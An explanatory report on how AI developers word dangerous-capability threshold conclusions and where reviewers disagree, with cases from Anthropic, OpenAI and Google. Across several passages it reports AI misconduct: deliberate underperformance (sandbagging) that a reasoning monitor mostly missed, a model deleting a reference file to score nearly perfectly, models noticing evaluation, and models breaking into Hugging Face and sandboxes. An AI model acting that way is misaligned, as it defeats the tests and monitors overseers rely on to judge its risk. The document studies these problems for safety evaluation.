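# How AI capability evaluations report danger thresholds, and whether reviewers judge them by the same standard

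## What a threshold conclusion says and who has to judge it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause severe harm, or help a person do it. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and often during training. They publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned from April 2025 to publish two documents with each launch, one on what the model can do and one on the protections around it.

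Such a report includes a threshold conclusion, the statement that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

A high test score is weak evidence of danger until someone has named the actor, the harm and the obstacle that the model removes. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's existing expertise, money, materials and access, and a model may add rungs to it. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it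 may help a state that has a nuclear industry while doing little for a lone individual.

Developers tie safeguards to thresholds because mistakes in either direction do harm. If a test misses a dangerous ability, developers may release a model that they should have held back. If the test is too strict, it restricts useful models for nothing, and people stop trusting it. A threshold sets in advance when developers must act. Under the two thresholds in OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. The disruption can be considerable. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*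 (2026) gives two causes for concern: early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an incident in which models under test had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one that September. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four joined later. By the end of 2025 twelve had published one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of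 the twelve use capability thresholds. GovAI also traces laws in California, New York and the European Union to these company policies. Companies keep revising the policies, so two reports from one company, a few months apart, may measure models against different thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, with a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own policy in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

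### From threat model to safeguard decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) follows one case from the first worry to the final decision. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system, and fears that it could let ordinary programmers attack critical infrastructure. The table shows each step of that case and who would usually judge it at an AI company.

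| Step | What it settles | In the infrastructure case | Who usually judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could do what harm, and how | A programmer without security training attacks the plant that employs him | Internal team, checked by an internal critic |
| Capability threshold | How able a model must be before that harm becomes likelier | It writes malicious code that spreads through the network unnoticed by standard security products | Executives, when they adopt the policy |
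| Test | What the model has to do | Spread through a network and do damage, such as wiping a server | Internal team or outside evaluator |
| Score cut-off | Which result signals that the threshold has, or has not, been reached | Success in 10% of attempts | Internal team |
| Overall judgement | What all the evidence says together | Experts analyse the results | Internal team and critic, then outside evaluators and public readers |
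| Safeguard decision | What to do about it | Allow the system or refuse it | Executives, and regulators where the law gives them a say |

Much of the work of designing the test is deciding what to leave out. The programmer in this case can already write code and is already inside the network, so the test does not need to cover general coding skill or scouting from outside. It should measure the ability he lacks, which is getting from one machine to the next while his code keeps running.

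Gekker and colleagues use the word "threshold" both for code that goes unnoticed and for the 10% figure. It is safer to separate the two, because the first is a claim about when a model becomes dangerous and the second is a claim about which test result indicates that danger. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric is any good.

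Gekker and colleagues argue that a good threshold is one that would lead experts to consensus when they see the results. They want people to argue about what the threshold means while designing the test, not after seeing the scores. Published policies seldom make that easy. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons, in the version METR quotes, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave flexibility while the science is young. METR found that xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark numbers, which are easier to check but can't show whether a model is dangerous if the test is irrelevant.

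### The people who judge

Most of the judging happens inside the company. A team designs the tests, runs them and drafts the conclusion. A second group may look for faults. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a threat model, a chain of numbered claims, limitations and an overall assessment, followed by a review of that assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Executives, who also bear the commercial cost of a delay, make the final decision.

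Outside evaluators take part at the company's invitation or under a rule the company has set for itself. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Outside evaluators may agree with a company about the level of danger but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's alert threshold, an early-warning level that triggers closer assessment.

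So far, regulators mostly judge the procedure developers follow. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds and assess models against them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would go much further by letting regulators block a release, or even training, when they find the risk unacceptable.

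Public readers see the least evidence. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Rival companies are in a similar position. OpenAI admits in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

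### Ruling a capability in or out

Ruling a capability in or out means showing with high confidence that a model has it or lacks it. Ruling one out is much harder. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Trying to bring out an ability through prompts, tools and further training is called elicitation.

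Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of memory errors. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had set a cut-off at 50% would have wrongly cleared the model based on the first result.

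Developers have made this mistake in milder form. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concedes that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and that better technique may not fix this.

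Their argument applies most strongly to models that might act on their own, since such a model could use abilities that no tester ever found. Misuse by people is easier to rule out, because evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this could work in principle but think that current evaluations fall short, and they point out that the advantage disappears once someone steals or publishes the model. An evaluation can therefore rule out a capability only for attackers with a certain level of skill and access.

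A pass can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that solved a hacking puzzle by printing the contents of a file it had never opened, evidently because the puzzle was in its training data. Another model, asked to reproduce a reference file, deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and scored almost perfectly. Passing a test shows that a model has the capability only if there was no easier way to pass.

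A developer that can rule a capability neither in nor out may choose a precautionary classification, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This uncertainty can also be temporary. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

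### Where reviewers can differ

Two careful people can read the same model report and disagree about what the capability threshold means, which score indicates that a model has reached it, or how much proof is enough (the reviewer's standard of proof).

In an invented example, a policy sets its threshold at a model that can "significantly help a person with basic laboratory training to make a dangerous virus". The developer tests its model with written questions about failed experiments. The model scores 62%, compared with a human baseline of 50%, the average score of experts on the same questions. The developer had set its cut-off at 75%, so it reports that the model has not crossed the threshold.

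- A virologist agrees that it has not, but for her own reason. She takes "make" to cover the whole job, from getting the materials to handling live cultures, and advice on failed experiments is a small part of that. No score on this test would change her mind.
- A biosecurity officer concludes that the model has crossed. He reads the threshold as the developer does and rejects the cut-off: a beginner with an adviser better than the average expert has significant help, so for him anything above 50% counts.
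- A statistician accepts the officer's reading and his 50% mark. She will not sign either conclusion on the strength of one set of questions, and says only that the developer cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

More test questions might settle the matter for the statistician but would not help the other two. The virologist and the developer agree on the verdict, but they would disagree if a model scored 80%.

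All three disputes have real counterparts. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it set one threshold at AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. The difference is large because research also depends on computing power, so researchers who get twice as much done may not produce twice the progress.

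Cut-offs depend on how evaluators score and what they choose to test. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that gets 90% of a long task right but fails the last step gets zero. Gekker and colleagues think this is suitable when the concern is a model acting alone, but prefer partial credit when the concern is a model helping a person. The choice of test can matter even more. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of hands-on steps. A cut-off based on the written task would therefore have indicated uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with a model than without it, while one based on the laboratory work would not. The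 trial does not rule out a small effect, and developers have since surpassed the models it used.

The policies give little guidance on what counts as proof that a model is below a threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed release under ordinary protections if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The developer had to show this, but it also judged what distance was sufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments more subjective than it would like. Even after seeing the confidential evidence at Anthropic, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

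## How developers word their conclusions

The newest model reports date from November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the 17th, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its main conclusion, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), is that both models "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 about a week earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company decided that this model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

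Threshold conclusions take five forms, which differ in what the developer claims about the model and in what it then has to do:

- Crossed. The developer claims that the model has the ability, and must apply the safeguards that its policy attaches to the threshold.
- Not crossed. The developer claims that the model falls short, and has no further duty at that level.
- Cannot be ruled out, so treated as crossed. The developer applies the safeguards without claiming that the model has the ability.
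- Alert threshold reached, but capability threshold not. The developer must look more closely, but does not yet need the full safeguards.
- No more capable than a model already assessed. The developer carries over the earlier model's conclusion, usually along with its safeguards.

### Crossed: Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means having extra defences. The second condition is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

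OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and from internal tests run over the previous few days. It gave no scores and didn't name the tests, so outside readers could not check the conclusion. OpenAI responded by pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and by monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

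By 1 September, OpenAI was making a claim about the model itself, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and this time it described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

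Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) showed that the suspicion about ExploitBench was justified. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. The expert-led tests are stronger evidence because the experts supervised only for safety and could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It took 29 hours to break out of the browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Against the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

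OpenAI never said which of the two conditions Astra had met. In its plain-language summary, which it repeated at release in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI credits the model with finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". This wording is close to the exploit condition, but it omits the requirement to cover flaws of all severities and replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems". The card describes two such targets in detail. A reader who takes "many" literally could accept every result and still want to see more targets before agreeing that Astra had crossed the threshold.

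The outside evidence is mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Their set-ups also differed, since Irregular tested without access to the public internet.

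The conclusion would be in doubt if other teams could not reproduce the attacks without human help, or if Astra failed against a wider range of production systems. Failures alone would be weak grounds for reversing it because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, such failures may reflect the testers' technique. OpenAI has since extended the classification to both GPT-6.2 models.

For AI self-improvement, too, OpenAI reported "not crossed" before it reported a crossing. In September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not reach High. The model had solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which was below the company's cut-off. Eleven weeks later, in November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model above the threshold that it was "deploying externally". That wording does not rule out an earlier crossing by a model used only inside the company.

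### Cannot be ruled out: the precautionary High

OpenAI first used precautionary classification for biology. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web, as High, and it classified GPT-5 the same way the following month. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give novices the meaningful help that defines High, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

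OpenAI gave its first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It again said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it added, as its reason for acting, that it could not rule this out. A developer can lack definitive evidence whether it has a faint suspicion or is nearly certain. "Cannot rule out" is more informative because it means that the developer looked for grounds to exclude the ability and did not find enough. A critic could challenge that claim with a test in which the model was pushed hard and still failed at something the threshold requires.

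OpenAI's September 2026 biological classification of GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and based the cut-off for each on human experts' scores. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
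|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three results out of four above the cut-off and concluded that it should treat Astra "precautionarily" as High. Two of those three results are doubtful. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI gave it credit for 16 questions, out of 60, that it had declined to answer fully. OpenAI may also retire that test and TroubleshootingBench because it suspects that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Without those two tests, Astra has one result above the cut-off and one below.

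None of this makes the precaution unreasonable, since precautionary classifications are meant for cases where the evidence is mixed. OpenAI also says that it could change its mind based on studies of whether people do better in a real laboratory with the model's help. The laboratory trial described earlier was such a study, but it tested older models.

OpenAI's summaries tend to omit that a rating is precautionary. In the detailed biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it is "treating" the model as High and gives its reasons for caution. In the summary at the start of the same assessment, it writes that it has "determined that Astra reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. A reader of the summary alone would think that OpenAI had equally firm evidence for both ratings. The summary of the GPT-6.2 card has much the same wording, although Mowshowitz notes that scores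 on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly.

Something similar happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, said the company was "treating" its three new models as High. Its August announcement about Astra said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". The difference may not matter to OpenAI's own staff, because the safeguards are the same, but these are different claims to an outside reader who wants to know what the model can do.

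### Alert threshold reached: Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The company also sets an alert threshold below each one. An alert threshold is a test result suggesting that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. A model that reaches the alert threshold undergoes a closer assessment of whether it has also reached the critical level.

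Google concluded, for example, that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had in November 2025, but still gave attackers less help than the critical level requires. A critic would have to show that Google's closer assessment underestimated the model. Another high score on the early-warning tests would not challenge the conclusion, because Google already accepts that the model reached the alert threshold.

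Google and OpenAI can therefore respond to similar uncertainty in opposite ways. When GPT-5.3-Codex came close enough to High to worry OpenAI, the company applied the safeguards without deciding whether the model had reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close enough to the cyber level to trigger an alert, but Google concluded that the model was still below it. The first model is labelled High and the second below its threshold, but this doesn't show that the first is more dangerous, because the labels also reflect what each company does when it is unsure.

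Google's newest report, for Gemini 4 Argon, seems closer to OpenAI's practice. Google announced the model at the end of September 2026 and published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that the summary of the safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Failing to rule out a threshold amounts to a precautionary classification only if Google also applies the safeguards for that threshold. Despite the safety report's length, Mowshowitz often found scores in it that he could not interpret.

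Google also added a second set of levels, the tracked capability levels, to its policy in April 2026. Readers of Argon's report therefore have to check whether "level" means a tracked level or a critical one, which readers of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro reports did not have to do.

### Not crossed: CB-2 and its rewording

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, which is on general release, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which goes to vetted users. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged,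 "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic has changed its definition of CB-2. In the February 2026 version of its policy, the threshold was significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert members, in making weapons far more destructive than those of past catastrophes. Anthropic then reworded it and reported the change in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. By September, the test was whether a model was "functionally replacing rare expert talent". This is a different standard, because a model that halves the time a team of virologists needs can help them a great deal without replacing any of them.

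Anthropic asked teams to use Mythos 5.2 to work on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. According to the passages of the report that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants on the virus problem and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

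Those figures suggest that the model gives significant help, although the participants' own estimates are weak evidence and the problems are only proxies for weapons work. Anthropic's reasons for saying that the model had not crossed the threshold concern the quality of its judgement. Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading scientist, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it can help one. The case would have been harder to decide under the February wording, although Anthropic would still have had to assess how destructive the resulting weapons could be.

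Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The complaint is fair, because Anthropic's reasons suggest that a model would overturn the conclusion if it judged novelty reliably and produced plans that experts consider feasible, but the company does not specify how reliable or how feasible. If a team's report scored 5 out of 10, two reviewers could agree on every result and still disagree about the verdict.

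OpenAI does attach numbers to its nearest equivalent, the Critical threshold for biology. This threshold covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle without people. In September, OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra against four cut-offs, using a version without safety training where that training would have led the model to refuse.

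- Predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package: 0.528, with a cut-off of 0.600.
- Predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein: 0.40 at best, with a cut-off of 0.60.
- Predicting which bat coronaviruses would enter which mammals' cells: 0.45 at best, with a cut-off of 0.75.
- Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host would evolve together: 12.58 at best, with a cut-off of 9.40, on a scale where lower is better.

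Numerical cut-offs make this "not crossed" easier to challenge, but they don't establish what the threshold means. OpenAI wrote that it was "difficult" to set three of the four cut-offs, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called all four preliminary. It also wrote that none of the results was "above the Critical threshold", although Astra had only failed to pass score cut-offs. The tasks involve prediction from laboratory data, and none requires the model to design a dangerous pathogen or complete a whole project. A model could pass a cut-off without being able to help make a weapon, and it might help an expert in ways these tasks don't measure. OpenAI also didn't state how many of the four cut-offs a model would have to pass, though for High it acted on three out of four.

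A low score can mean little, as one test that OpenAI is now retiring shows. The model had to pick out which proteins in sets of five would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra, which is more capable in most other respects, scored zero. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each set had only one right answer.

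Some "not crossed" conclusions cite a specific failure, so readers can tell what result would change the verdict. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 models were not Critical in cybersecurity because they could find flaws and pieces of exploits but were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. Later that summer, Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system by itself, which was much of what GPT-5.6 had not done, and OpenAI changed its classification.

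All these conclusions assume that the model was trying to do well. OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When testers told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests, but it does mean that monitoring Astra's reasoning can't confirm that it didn't.

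Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, of all recent Claude models, this one most often stated a suspicion that it was being evaluated. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### No more capable than a model already assessed

A developer that releases a model every few weeks can save work by comparing each one with the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The reasons given are that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable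 5.1. It bases its conclusion about AI research on Opus 5.5's abilities being "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1, and on internal measures of how fast the company's research is moving.

A conclusion based on comparison with an earlier model can be wrong in two ways. The new model may be more capable than the comparison suggested, for instance because it has overcome an old weakness. Or the conclusion about the earlier model may have been wrong, in which case every later classification that relies on it is wrong too. The second is a real risk for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic had been uncertain about Mythos 5.1, and comparing the two models cannot remove that uncertainty. The caveat appears only in the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, so someone reading the summary of the Opus 5.5 card would not learn of it.

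Small differences also add up. Opus 5.5 was modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and in November Mowshowitz described the biological results for Mythos 5.2 as "a modest improvement all around". He thinks this step is unlikely to have taken the model over the CB-2 threshold, but he is not convinced that the method will catch the step that does. A developer can guard against this by comparing every new model with the last one it assessed in full, or with the threshold itself. Anthropic did some of that for Opus 5.5 by re-examining the specific weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5.1, which was a stronger check than comparing overall scores would have been.

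### The three developers' thresholds side by side

OpenAI and Google use "critical" for different levels of capability, so comparing their labels can mislead. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two levels, while Google's policy uses the word for every "critical capability level", including the one for help to actors with modest resources. A Gemini model that reached Google's critical level for biology would be closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

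A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it helps an expert develop a new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether the model can take the place of scarce experts. A model that made a good virologist much more effective but couldn't do her job might therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without reaching CB-2.

The gap is widest in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports its cyber results separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy, and in the summaries of its September cards it does not state whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It comes closest when it says it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. It still restricts access. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, and that Fable 5.2, the generally released version of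 the same model, blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. The lack of a "Critical" label on a Claude model is therefore not evidence that it is weaker than Astra.

In the table, the wording for Google is that of its policy from September 2025, before it added the tracked levels.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Where similar labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical capability level: enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google's "critical" level is near OpenAI's High. Only OpenAI fixes a past year for comparison |
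| Novel biological and chemical weapons | CB-2: functionally replaces rare experts | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | No separate level | Helping an expert is enough for OpenAI's Critical but not for CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | No threshold conclusion in the September 2026 summaries | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Critical capability level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | OpenAI defines what the model can do, Google how much harm could follow |
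| Cyberattacks, higher level | No threshold conclusion in the September 2026 summaries | Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | No separate level | Only OpenAI has a label for this level, so a missing label elsewhere is not a finding of lower ability |

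## Cases in which outside readers disputed a conclusion

### OpenAI's o3, "on the cusp" of High

In April 2025 OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3 and concluded that it had not reached the High threshold for biology. The company added that, based on several of its tests, its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, objected that the scores hardly supported OpenAI's conclusion of "not crossed". OpenAI had reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It considered one test nearly saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to tell models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. To Stein-Perlman, these results seemed to suggest that o3 had the dangerous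 ability, and they certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise, how it used the scores to estimate how much help a novice would receive, or which results would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI could have answered that written questions don't test laboratory work, but then readers also needed to know that no score on the four tests could have shown that a model had crossed the danger threshold.

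Stein-Perlman also found other results reported without a standard for judging them. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons, with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI wrote that its models did not solve professional-level hacking puzzles often enough, but never said what success rate would be enough. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them.

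He also doubted some of the scores, because the companies' elicitation looked weak. On one group of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's testing, although the older Sonnet 3.6 had scored 0.51 in earlier testing by METR. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

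OpenAI never had to define "on the cusp", because three months later it began to treat new models as High in biology. It made those classifications as a precaution, so they don't prove the forecast right. OpenAI later published biology cut-offs for GPT-6 Astra, which partly answer the objection because readers can dispute a specific cut-off, as they couldn't with o3.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and a rule of "under half"

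Anthropic published a cut-off for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the dispute was over whether it was strict enough. The capability threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Crossing it would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a written argument that the model was well enough aligned, or closely enough monitored, not to pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing goals of its own.

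Until then, Anthropic had ruled this threshold out with automated tests. It set the cut-offs so that a model scoring below them clearly could not do the job, while a model scoring above them would need a closer look. Opus 4.5 reached most of them. In the model's system card, Anthropic stressed that it had "just barely reached" the cut-offs, which is true of a set of small research projects on which it scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. This is less true of some other tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where the model made the code run 16.5 times as fast and the cut-off was an expert's speedup of 4 times.

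These tasks resemble parts of a junior researcher's work, but they don't show whether a model can keep a project going for weeks, deal with colleagues and notice when the plan has gone wrong. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.5 would fail at all of that, and it turned to its own staff to support this belief. Eighteen people, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of the programming tool Claude Code, each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half of them believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of them believed it could, and the median estimate was twofold, a 100% improvement. Two people did call the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

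Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a model could satisfy Anthropic's rule that under half of surveyed staff say it can do the job and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. With 18 participants, the rule allows eight to say yes. Greenblatt thought that even a quarter saying yes would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model could do the job. A majority rule makes sense for deciding what a group wants, but Anthropic was using staff answers as evidence of what the model could do. If eight experienced researchers report that a model can do a junior colleague's work, their reports are still evidence even if the other ten haven't seen it happen.

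The result was zero, far below what the rule allowed, so the rule's weakness did not affect the outcome. Greenblatt also complained that Anthropic had not published the exact questions, and he wanted staff to have had the model for more than a week or two before they answered. He wanted harder automated tests too, built from tasks that take a person a week or two and that Anthropic's junior researchers can do fairly reliably.

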